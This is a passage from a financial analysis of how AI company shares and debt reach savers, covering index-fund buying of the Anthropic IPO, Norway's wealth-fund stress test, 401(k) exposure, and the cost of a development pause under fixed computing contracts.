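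Estimates that cover all the main indexes are higher. Berenberg, a bank, expected purchases of more than $19 billion in the first month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*. Intropic, a firm that forecasts index changes, put the purchases at 29% of the shares in the offering. Berenberg's $19 billion is 23% of the $81 billion that the offering was worth before the underwriters took up their option on extra shares, so the two forecasts are fairly close.

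After these first purchases, index funds have to buy more SpaceX stock as more shares become available for trading. In June, those available shares, known as the float, were 4.5% of the company's value, and SpaceX's weight in the Morningstar index was 0.15%. If the index had counted the whole company, the weight would have been a little over 3%. If the float doubled and the share price stayed the same, the Total Stock Market fund would need another $3.2 billion of SpaceX shares.

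### Small investors and insiders

Both companies also sold an unusually large number of shares directly to small investors. SpaceX set aside as much as 30% of its offering for them, according to Shopifreaks' *S&P Dow Jones Indices refuses to fast-track SpaceX and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic reserved up to 20%, when 5% to 10% is typical, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Reserving Up to 20% of Its IPO for Retail Investors* (2026). Hughes's *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* reports that small investors ultimately received about 15%. Unlike savers with index funds in workplace pensions, these investors had chosen to buy the shares.

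Insiders agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling their shares for a set time after the listing. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table below shows the most that holders may sell at each stage, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The last row is from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

| Date | Shares released, up to |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
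| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| After the next quarter's results, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | 3.0 billion |

The first release was for employees, directors and officers other than the founders. The seven co-founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year.

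### Whether savers are paying for early investors' exit

Parekh compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, because the funds must buy whatever stocks their index includes. Anthropic seems to fit the comparison. Its pre-IPO holders paid an average of $11.49 a share, so at $121 their shares are worth more than ten times what they paid. Up to 303 million of those shares can be sold when a lock-up ends on 15 December, six days before Nasdaq-100 funds must own the stock.

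In Anthropic's IPO itself, however, existing holders sold only 23.65 million of the original 980 million shares, and the company sold the rest, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Existing holders sold none in SpaceX's IPO, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Insiders may benefit afterwards, when index funds buy on the open market from anybody who wants to sell. But Intropic's 29% amounts to about 284 million shares, fewer than the December release alone. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that employees may receive later, so early investors who want to sell most of their holdings will need many other buyers.

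Index funds don't necessarily pay an inflated price. Traders know in advance when the funds will buy, so they can buy earlier and sell to the funds, which may raise the price that savers pay. But SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). That one-day fall may have had other causes, and it doesn't show what the funds would have paid if the index had waited longer to add the company.

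Index providers reply that an index without some of the country's largest companies misrepresents the market. Morningstar's *Big IPO Energy* (2026) adds that deciding when to buy is a job for active managers. A provider that excluded a company because its shares looked expensive would be picking stocks, and savers who choose index funds have usually decided not to pay anyone to do that.

The argument for inclusion is weaker when a company has a very small float. If SpaceX's shares had doubled in the year after it listed, a total-market fund without them would have missed a gain of about 0.15%, or $15 on $10,000. Waiting a year would therefore have made the fund only slightly less accurate, and savers would have had a year of published results and market prices before they bought. The argument becomes much stronger as the float grows, because leaving out a company with a weight of 3% could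 noticeably change a fund's return. The S&P 500's wait seems the better protection for savers in the first year, but most of Anthropic's shares could be in the float by November 2027, so S&P 500 funds may have to make a far larger purchase all at once.

### Whether assured buyers weaken investors' discipline

Investors can put pressure on a company by refusing to buy its shares or by selling them. An index fund can do neither while the company stays in the index. Small investors' money is also "less sensitive to price", according to a PitchBook analyst quoted in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). Adding Intropic's 29% to the 15% that small investors received, up to 44% of the offered shares could end up with holders who exert little pressure. The true figure is probably lower, because small investors can sell, and some will have sold to the index funds.

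Anthropic would probably have found enough buyers without index funds. Hughes reports that institutional investors ordered well over $500 billion of shares and that more than half of the bidders got none. Some may have bid more because they expected to sell to index funds later, but it's hard to know how many. Investors who were free to sell still moved the price a good deal, and the shares fell by as much as 15% on their second day of trading.

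This pressure is strongest when a company needs to raise money. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September, before the offering added more, so a low share price may not affect it much for some time. That cash probably weakens investors' influence more than the index rules do.

Assured buying also doesn't clearly favour faster AI development. An index fund would keep its Anthropic shares whether the company paused training or cut corners on safety. The S&P 500's profit test, however, gives a developer a reason to become profitable sooner. If Anthropic made a loss because it held back a model for safety reasons, the loss could delay its entry to the index. A pause in training might bring entry forward, since training is one of a developer's largest costs.

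## Retirement savings: Norway's state fund and American 401(k) accounts

Norwegians and Americans own many of the same AI firms, but in different ways. Norway invests its oil and gas revenue abroad through the Government Pension Fund Global. The state owns the fund, so no Norwegian has a personal account in it. If the fund's shares fall, the government eventually has less to spend on hospitals and schools. An American with a 401(k) owns the account and bears the loss personally.

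### What Norway owns

Norway's state fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) at the end of June 2026, and 72.1% of it was in shares, according to *The investments* (2026) by Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund. The fund's value comes to roughly $410,000 per person in Norway. It holds stakes in about 7,100 companies and owns, on average, 1.5% of every listed company in the world.

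The table shows the fund's ten largest shareholdings at the end of June. Most of the values come from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026). The TSMC value is converted from the $34 billion reported in The Business Times' *Norway wealth fund posts record US$184 billion profit* (2026).

| Company | Type | Value, billion kroner | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
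| Nvidia | Chip supplier | 612 | 2.7% |
| Apple | Not counted as an AI firm | 522 | 2.3% |
| Alphabet | Cloud company and model developer | 499 | 2.2% |
| Microsoft | Cloud company | 347 | 1.5% |
| TSMC | Chip supplier | about 336 | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Cloud company | 315 | 1.4% |
| Broadcom | Chip supplier | 232 | 1.0% |
| Samsung Electronics | Chip supplier | 223 | 1.0% |
| ASML | Chip equipment supplier | 175 | 0.8% |
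| SK Hynix | Chip supplier | 174 | 0.8% |

These ten make up about 15% of the fund and 21% of the value of its shares. *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020* (Skjeseth, 2026) reports that Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, put the ten largest at 20% of the fund's value, but that figure probably refers to the shares alone. If we leave out Apple and add Meta, Micron and AMD, which are also among the fifteen largest holdings, the resulting twelve AI firms make up just under 15% of the fund.

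Almost none of this money is in companies that mainly develop models. The fund is not allowed to invest in private equity, so it couldn't buy shares in OpenAI, or in Anthropic before November. Its stake in SpaceX was worth $1.22 billion in June, or about 0.05% of the fund.

AI firms account for a much larger share of the fund's recent returns than of its holdings. In the first half of 2026, the fund earned 9.4%, or 1,753 billion kroner before currency changes. Technology shares earned 1,065 billion of that, roughly 60%, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026). The ten companies that contributed most earned 857 billion, nearly half of the total, and nine of them supply chips or chip-making equipment. Samsung alone earned the fund 138 billion kroner, three times as much as Nvidia, although the fund's Nvidia holding is far larger.

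The gains therefore depended mostly on orders for hardware. A slowdown that left existing AI services running but stopped new data centres would hurt the companies that have recently earned the most for Norway's fund.

### The stress test of an AI-led fall

Every year, the fund's managers estimate how several very bad scenarios would affect it. The "AI correction" scenario in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* begins when heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Investors lower their forecasts of companies' cash flows and demand a higher return for the risk of owning shares. The effects spread beyond technology because people who have lost money spend less and lenders become nervous. Central banks then cut short-term interest rates, and bond prices rise.

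To quantify this scenario, the managers first use past crises and models to decide how far the main drivers of returns would move. For shares, these drivers include dividend growth and the equity risk premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. The managers then estimate how strongly each type of asset would respond and compare the resulting prices with current ones. The table gives the results for the portfolio at the end of 2025.

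| Asset | Value, billion kroner | Change | Gain or loss, billion kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and infrastructure | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

A 53% fall in shares is larger than the 41% fall the managers found when they applied the price changes of the 2008 financial crisis to the same portfolio. In that calculation, the whole fund lost 30%. But expensive shares can halve in price after fairly small changes in expectations. Under the textbook formula for share prices, a share that will pay $2 next year costs $100 if investors require an 8% annual return and expect the payout to grow 6% a year. If they come to require 9% and expect growth of only 4.75%, the price drops to about $47, even though the company still pays $2 next year. The fund's model is more detailed, but these two changes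 also account for most of the fall in it.

The estimated loss in the AI scenario nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%, according to Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026). The index had become more concentrated, but the managers had also made the scenario harsher by assuming a crash across a wider range of shares, so the fund didn't necessarily become twice as risky.

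The bond gain is perhaps the weakest assumption. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's bonds lost 3.5% because interest rates rose, while its shares gained 0.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). A central bank worried about inflation may not cut rates quickly in a crash. If bonds held their value instead of rising in the AI scenario, the fund would lose about 38%.

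The test also doesn't estimate the cost of a deliberate slowdown, because its scenario is one in which AI falls short of expectations. A delay for safety reasons would probably cost less, since companies might still earn most of the profits eventually, but investors could sell heavily before they were sure of that.

Norway's government normally spends no more than 3% of the state fund each year, and this year's budget takes 579 billion kroner from it, a quarter of all spending (Tangen, 2026, *The Finance Speech*). If the fund lost 35% of its June value, the 3% limit would drop to about 442 billion kroner. The government would have to find the other 137 billion, nearly 6% of the national budget, elsewhere or temporarily exceed the limit, as the rule allows in a crisis.

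In a grimmer example from Tangen, a depression wipes out 80% of the value of the fund's shares and the limit falls to around 290 billion kroner. The cut would be as large as the defence budget and the running costs of every hospital in Norway combined.

### Why Norway keeps its AI shares

Tangen has little freedom to act on these warnings. The finance ministry requires the fund to follow a broad index closely, and Tangen told IPE that the fund does not have the "risk budget" to move away from technology shares. Parliament would have to change the strategy, and that normally takes years.

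The ministry asked Norges Bank in February 2026 for its view of concentration in the index, and the bank advised against a limit on any company, sector or country. It mainly argued that a limit may cause an investor to miss the returns of the most successful companies. When it tested limits on single companies using the fund's index since 1994, lower limits consistently produced lower returns. The bank also doubts that a limit would restrict the intended holdings. AI firms belong to several official sectors, so a cap on technology would miss some of them. A cap on single companies would stop working if a company split in two, even though the fund would own the same business as before.

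The second argument seems stronger than the first. The largest technology companies have kept outperforming since 1994, so almost any rule that sold them would look bad over that period. Tangen has called the last thirty years abnormal and attributed the fund's high share returns largely to luck. The bank itself notes that US concentration peaked in the late 1960s and around 2000, and that about a decade of weak returns followed each peak. It also finds only modest differences between returns after high and low concentration across all the periods it studied.

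Norges Bank would rather consider putting more money into assets that don't trade on an exchange. The fund also has a rule that brings shares back towards 70% of its value after large price moves. In the AI scenario, shares would fall to about half of the fund, and it would have to buy roughly 2,700 billion kroner of them (close to $280 billion) to get back to 70%. Norway would then be one of the largest buyers of shares in AI firms during the crash.

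AustralianSuper, Australia's largest pension fund, has more freedom to choose its investments. In December 2025, it told the Financial Times that it planned to reduce its allocation to global shares during 2026 because it was concerned that the AI boom might be slowing. Selling early can also mean missing gains. The shares held by Norway's fund returned 13% in the first half of 2026. A fund with similar shares that sold a tenth of them in January would have missed a gain worth 1.3% of its share portfolio, minus whatever it earned on the proceeds.

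### Following $100,000 in a 401(k)

Many Americans with a 401(k) use a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares when the saver is young and moves gradually into bonds as retirement approaches. The Vanguard Target Retirement 2035 Fund, for people who plan to retire around then, had $129 billion in assets at the end of June 2026. It held 40.4% of its money in US shares, 27.2% in foreign shares and the rest in bonds, according to Vanguard (2026).

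The US part is a fund that covers the whole American market. In June, Nvidia made up 6.4% of that fund, Apple 5.9%, Alphabet 5.2%, Microsoft 3.8%, Amazon 3.2% and Broadcom 2.5%, according to Vanguard (2026). Together, the six came to 27.0%. The amount that a saver has in them is:

amount in the six = savings × share in US stocks × weight of the six

A saver with $100,000 in the 2035 fund has about $10,900 invested in the six companies ($100,000 × 0.404 × 0.27). If all six fell 40% and nothing else changed, the saver would lose about $4,400.

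The next table repeats the calculation for funds with other retirement dates. The US share of the 2030 fund is Vanguard's figure for June. The US share of the 2045 fund is an end-of-April figure from Stock Analysis' *Vanguard Target Retirement 2045 Fund (VTIVX)* (2026).

| Planned retirement | Share in US stocks | In the six companies | Loss if the six fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2030 | 35.5% | $9,600 | $3,800 |
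| Around 2035 | 40.4% | $10,900 | $4,400 |
| Around 2045 | 49.0% | $13,200 | $5,300 |

The saver retiring in 2035 has about $8,500 in the five companies other than Apple. The figure rises to about $16,600 for all AI-related companies in the US, if they make up about 41% of the US market, as they did of the S&P 500 by one rough estimate for December. The saver also owns shares in TSMC, Samsung and other foreign suppliers through the fund's foreign holdings, which are not included in that figure.

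The exposure also changes without the saver deciding anything. Between June and September, the ten largest companies rose from 33.4% to 36.1% of the US market fund, according to Vanguard. AI shares have fallen a good deal since September, so the weights are probably close to their June levels again.

A $4,400 loss would not ruin a saver with $100,000. The main risk is that other shares fall too. If the 2035 fund's shares fell 53% and its bonds rose 10%, as in Norway's AI scenario, $100,000 would shrink to about $67,400. That loss is more than seven times the loss from the six companies alone, though the comparison is rough because Norway owns a different mix of shares. Owning fewer AI shares would not protect a saver from most of the market-wide loss.

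Professional forecasts of a crash are usually milder. Capital Economics, a research firm, expected the AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 to fall more than 20% by the end of that year, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. A 20% fall across the fund's US shares would cost the 2035 saver about $8,100.

A saver's age matters as much as the size of the fall. In a crash, the saver who retires around 2045 would lose more on paper, but can keep paying in for nearly twenty years and would buy shares at lower prices afterward. Someone retiring around 2030 would lose less but may have to sell before prices recover.

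### Who owns the shares, and who would spend less

Many Americans have little or nothing in the stock market. According to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of US families owned shares in 2022, including through funds and retirement accounts, and the median holding among those families was about $52,000. In mid-2025, the richest tenth of households owned about 87% of the shares and mutual funds held by households, and the poorer half owned about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's separate figures on the distribution of wealth. Those figures exclude 401(k) accounts, which are somewhat more evenly spread.

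For American households as a whole, however, shares have rarely mattered more. Counting those in funds and pensions, they made up about 45% of households' financial assets in mid-2025, the highest share on record. (Financial assets don't include houses.)

People tend to spend more when their shares gain value and less when their shares lose value, which economists call the wealth effect. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek measured it in 2021 by comparing American counties where residents owned many shares with counties where they owned few. They found that each extra dollar of share wealth raised spending by about 3.2 cents a year. By that estimate, someone who lost $4,400 on shares would spend about $140 less a year.

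The effect is much more serious when everybody's shares fall at once. In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households over $20 trillion and cut economic growth by about two percentage points. Applying the figure of 3.2 cents per dollar to $20 trillion gives nearly the same result, $640 billion, or about 2% of the US economy.

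Wealthy households would make most of these spending cuts, because they own most of the shares. But restaurant staff and builders depend on that spending for their wages, so people who have never owned shares could lose their jobs in a crash.

### Whether governments protect the boom

On 24 November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession", he wrote on X, adding that the country should not go backwards.

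Sacks was talking about investment and growth and didn't mention share prices or pensions, but some critics took the remark as a hint that the government would rescue AI firms in trouble. Earlier the same month, Sacks had said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. The two statements are compatible, since a government can let one company fail and still want the industry to keep spending.

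The following month, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. In the order, he justified light regulation by citing a race with foreign adversaries and the difficulty of complying with fifty sets of rules. Trump has also often presented record share prices and rising 401(k) balances as achievements of his administration. There is good evidence that the White House cares about share prices and that it opposes many limits on AI. The link between the two is an inference, and the wish to stay ahead of China could explain the same policy.

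The inference is less convincing because most voters don't have a lot to lose. About four in ten American families owned no shares in 2022, and half of those that did had less than about $52,000. Public opinion doesn't fit the inference well either. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Many of them must own shares, since well over half of families do. However, the question didn't mention financial losses, and support might weaken among people whose retirement savings had just fallen.

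Talk of slowing down has so far cost savers little. When the heads of several AI firms called for a slower pace in September 2026, the S&P 500 fell 0.6% in early trading, according to CBS News. For the saver with $100,000 in the 2035 fund, that was a loss of about $240. A binding pause could cost far more.

Voters with few shares may still have reason to fear a slowdown, because a recession threatens their jobs. This makes Sacks's argument about growth politically stronger than one about pensions. Wealthy shareholders may also have disproportionate influence, since they are more likely to vote and donate to campaigns.

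The tariffs of early 2025 offer some evidence of how large a market fall a US government will accept. Norges Bank Investment Management estimates that the price changes between 18 February and 8 April of that year would have reduced the value of the shares the fund held at the end of 2025 by 16.3%. The Trump administration went ahead with tariffs while share prices were falling, which suggests that losses to voters' savings do not always stop a policy the president wants. But on 9 April, Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days and admitted he had been watching the bond market. A government might similarly impose limits on AI and then loosen them once markets fell far enough.

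Sacks's warning is about companies' spending on data centres and equipment, so it applies much more to a ban on new data centres than to a rule that only delays the release of the most capable models.

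## Data-centre debt and long-term computing contracts

Companies have already signed contracts for much of the spending that Sacks wanted to protect. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and data centres, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The payments run until 2045. A developer with commitments like these can still slow down, but it would still owe most of the money.

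Hyperscalers' capital expenditure is forecast to reach $887 billion in 2026, about $440 billion more than in 2025. That increase equals around 1.4% of annual US GDP, but it adds less than that to US growth because the companies also build abroad and import many of their chips. Oxford Economics attributes about a third of recent growth to AI, but that figure also includes AI's wider effects.

### The cost of a pause when the bill is fixed

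Suppose a developer owes 100 a year for computing power, whatever its revenue, and has no other costs. The table compares its profit with that of a second developer, whose computing bill is always five-sixths of its revenue.

| | Revenue | Profit with a fixed bill of 100 | Profit with a flexible bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| After growth | 180 | 80 | 30 |
| During a pause | 90 | −10 | 15 |

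With its fixed bill, the first developer quadruples its profit if it grows by 50% and makes a loss if it pauses. The difference in profit between growing and pausing is 90 for the first developer and 15 for the second, which has the same revenues, so fixed contracts make the pause six times as expensive.

With savings of 50, the first developer could pause for five years before running out of money. A right to cancel contracts would help more. If the developer could drop a quarter of them, it would make a profit of 15 during the pause instead of a loss, though it would also have a quarter less computing power.

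Anthropic is closer to the first developer than the second. Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they can cut back much faster than Anthropic can. Anthropic warns of this mismatch in its IPO prospectus, NDTV Profit reports. Slower growth could leave the company short of cash and raise the risk of defaults.

### Which of Anthropic's commitments are firm

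The next table lists Anthropic's largest computing contracts. Most details come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The Google figure is a later one from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2bn | Five-year leases | No |
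| Google | at least $121.3bn | To July 2033 | No |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | To April 2036 | No |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | No |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | No, but it pays only for capacity delivered |
| Lambda | about $41.3bn | Into 2034 | $34.9bn lapses if Lambda fails to secure a site |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
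| Google and others, more chips | $125bn–$150bn | 2028–2031 | Planned, with no fixed amount |
| AMD | over $20bn | From 2027 | No, but it has no fixed amount |

("No" means that Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract or, for the Broadcom leases, if one side defaults.)

Published totals for these commitments vary widely, mainly because they include different contracts. The lowest, at least $417 billion, covers payments that Anthropic must make whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Adding cancellable and planned contracts would nearly double that total.

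The Wall Street Journal's total of about $450 billion, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, covers cloud contracts, most of them firm. It probably includes the cancellable SpaceX deal and leaves out the Broadcom leases, since the other cloud contracts the newspaper lists add up to only about $338 billion.

A third total, $518 billion, comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, about 80% of that was firm, under contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. The rest was with SpaceX's AI unit and AMD.

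The November total is the broadest. It includes leases that have not started yet, and it rose from $895.4 billion on 2 November to $900.9 billion eight days later. Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier figure was subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, that Anthropic must pay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that even the full November total excludes the planned Google chips and the AMD deal, because neither has a fixed price.

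The $682 billion figure is the most useful of these for judging the cost of a pause, but it covers nearly twenty years. The amount that falls due while revenue is low matters more.

### Whether Anthropic could afford to pause

Anthropic could easily pay the first year's bill of $70.7 billion, which covers the year to September 2027. Its $132 billion in cash, plus the roughly $100 billion it then raised from the IPO and a private share sale, would cover that three times over, even with no revenue.

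About $447.5 billion of the 2 November total falls due before 2031, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the first 12 months, and the remaining $378 billion averages about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, Mint reports. If a long pause held it there, revenue would fall $35 billion a year short of these payments, before paying any staff. Cancelling the SpaceX contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, would roughly close that gap until 2029.

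Investors expect Anthropic's revenue to grow substantially. Goldman Sachs' analysts forecast about $685 billion for 2030, but they don't expect the company to take in more cash than it spends over a full year until then.

Revenue might fall during a pause. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Some customers of those models would have kept paying for an older one if nothing better existed, but if Anthropic paused alone, they could switch to a rival's new model.

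A pause in training would also free computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats all its computing power as a single pool, and its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the third quarter, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

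If Anthropic stopped training for a few months, it could let customers use some of its researchers' computing capacity and buy less capacity at short notice, so its profit might well go up. Fixed contracts make losing revenue expensive because the payments stay the same, but a short pause in training need not reduce revenue until competitors pull ahead.

### CoreWeave and Oracle as suppliers

CoreWeave borrows money, fills data centres with Nvidia chips and rents them out, mostly to AI developers and larger cloud companies. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion and its operating profit was $207 million, but it paid $846 million in interest and made a net loss of $709 million, according to CoreWeave (2026).

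CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026), so the interest works out at roughly 7% a year. For the fourth quarter, it forecasts an even larger interest bill of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion. Its executives don't expect even an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028.

CoreWeave has customer contracts worth $132.5 billion, but it earns that money only as it delivers the computing capacity. It therefore has a strong reason to finish its data centres quickly. It raised the low end of its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to deliver capacity sooner.

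Slower construction across the industry could still help CoreWeave. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, argued before the results that less new supply would make existing capacity more valuable, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026). Recent prices fit this argument, as rents for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter when capacity was scarce.

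The short seller Jim Chanos estimates that CoreWeave earns only 2% to 3% before tax on its investments, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). If he is right, the company is borrowing at 7% to earn less than half as much, and needs rents to keep rising. A shortage of data centres would then be much better for it than a fall in demand from developers.

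Oracle, an established software company, has taken on a similar role on a larger scale. It secured more US data-centre capacity than any other cloud provider in the third quarter of 2025, much of it for OpenAI, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). OpenAI had by then announced more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations. If a large customer cuts back, Oracle can use its software profits to pay its lenders and landlords, whereas CoreWeave has no other business that could cover those payments.

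### Who bears the debt

Anthropic leases many of its chips from companies that exist only to own them. Each company borrows money to buy the chips and repays the loan from Anthropic's lease payments. Lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so they would normally charge a high interest rate. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that Broadcom and Google reassure lenders with guarantees, because both have longer track records and both gain when more of Google's chips are used.

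One such deal raised about $35 billion through the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Banks bought about $6 billion of the safest notes at a yield one percentage point above that of US government bonds, according to The Paypers. Broadcom also guarantees another $24 billion of senior notes. The last $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and trades at a yield of roughly 8.5%, Forkast reports. Apollo owns a life insurer, Athene, and life insurers regularly buy private debt, so some of the risk may reach people who have bought retirement annuities.

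In a larger deal that followed on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom makes up the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

Suppose Anthropic defaults with $60 billion outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion to bring the lenders' total recovery to $43.5 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $16.5 billion. The resale price could be very low, because fewer companies can use Google's chips than Nvidia's. It would probably be lowest in an industry-wide slump, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to default.

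Broadcom's shareholders therefore carry part of the risk, and Broadcom is one of the six large holdings of the 401(k) saver described earlier. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

Other bondholders lend directly to large companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have all borrowed to pay for AI expansion, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Their lenders have first claim on profits from advertising, shopping and software, so they are much less likely than CoreWeave's bondholders to go unpaid in an AI slowdown.

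### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that then buys $10 billion of its chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but no money has come in from outside the two companies.

Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amazon now owns nearly 15% of Anthropic's shares and Google about 13%. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power and develop rival models. Broadcom, Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD, which also supply Anthropic, bought shares alongside the IPO.

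Anthropic depends less on this money than it once did. Amazon has invested $13 billion, may invest another $20 billion and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Even if Anthropic received all $48 billion and spent it on Amazon's services, it would still need $62 billion from other sources to cover its $110 billion in minimum payments. Most of its revenue comes from businesses with no stake in it, although it makes nearly half of its sales through the three big cloud companies.

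The greater danger is that one piece of bad news would hurt the same companies in several ways. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI is less profitable than expected, in which share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay their debts, and promised revenue would never arrive.

Amazon could suffer all three losses. Its stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $160 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share. It also holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) and expects about $11 billion a year from the cloud contract. If a pause left every contract in force but brought Anthropic's share price down by a third, Amazon's paper loss would still exceed four years of those payments.

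Amazon has little formal power over Anthropic's pace of development, since its shares carry no votes and it has no board seat. Its financing may have more influence, because Amazon provides the money in $5 billion stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. This rewards Anthropic for using more chips, but not necessarily for releasing better models sooner.

### Why lenders prefer caution

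A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, however well the company does. Suppose a developer owes its lenders 100 and must choose between two plans. The cautious plan is certain to make the company worth 150. The bold plan has an even chance of making it worth 300 or 40.

| | Cautious plan | Bold plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | 100 | 70 |
| Shareholders receive | 50 | 100 |
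| Whole company | 150 | 170 |

Shareholders would choose the bold plan and lenders the cautious one. The newsletter thezvi makes a similar comparison for Anthropic, whose bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. If all goes well, the shares could earn far more than the 8.5% on the company's junior debt.

Lenders are cautious about default, and slower AI development may not reduce that risk. If AI killed everyone, thezvi points out, shares and bonds would do equally badly, so lenders have no special reason to guard against it. A safety pause that cut a borrower's revenue would worry them a great deal. Anthropic, for example, may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments. The interest rate is 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year on the full amount.

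Lenders slow construction more reliably. Interest rates rose in the autumn of 2026, and investors began to doubt whether companies like CoreWeave could carry so much debt. CoreWeave's shares fell about 42% in a month. Before it reported results on 10 November, its bonds due in 2031, which pay 9.75% a year on their face value, had fallen so far in price that they yielded more than 15%, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). If CoreWeave had to pay 15% on a new $10 billion loan, the interest would be $1.5 billion a year, $525 million more than at 9.75%. Its finance chief said the parent company would not take on more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027.

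Other infrastructure companies delayed their IPOs, including the data-centre operator Switch, the AI cloud company Nscale and SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. AirTrunk's property trust and the data-centre company Firmus pulled or paused theirs, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). Expensive financing was one cause, but Nscale also had to answer questions from SEC staff, and some companies didn't want to compete with Anthropic for investors' money.

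These delays could affect Anthropic even though it has plenty of cash. Nscale is supposed to supply it with up to $44.6 billion of computing capacity. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might not get all the capacity it had contracted for if its partners couldn't raise the money to buy chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

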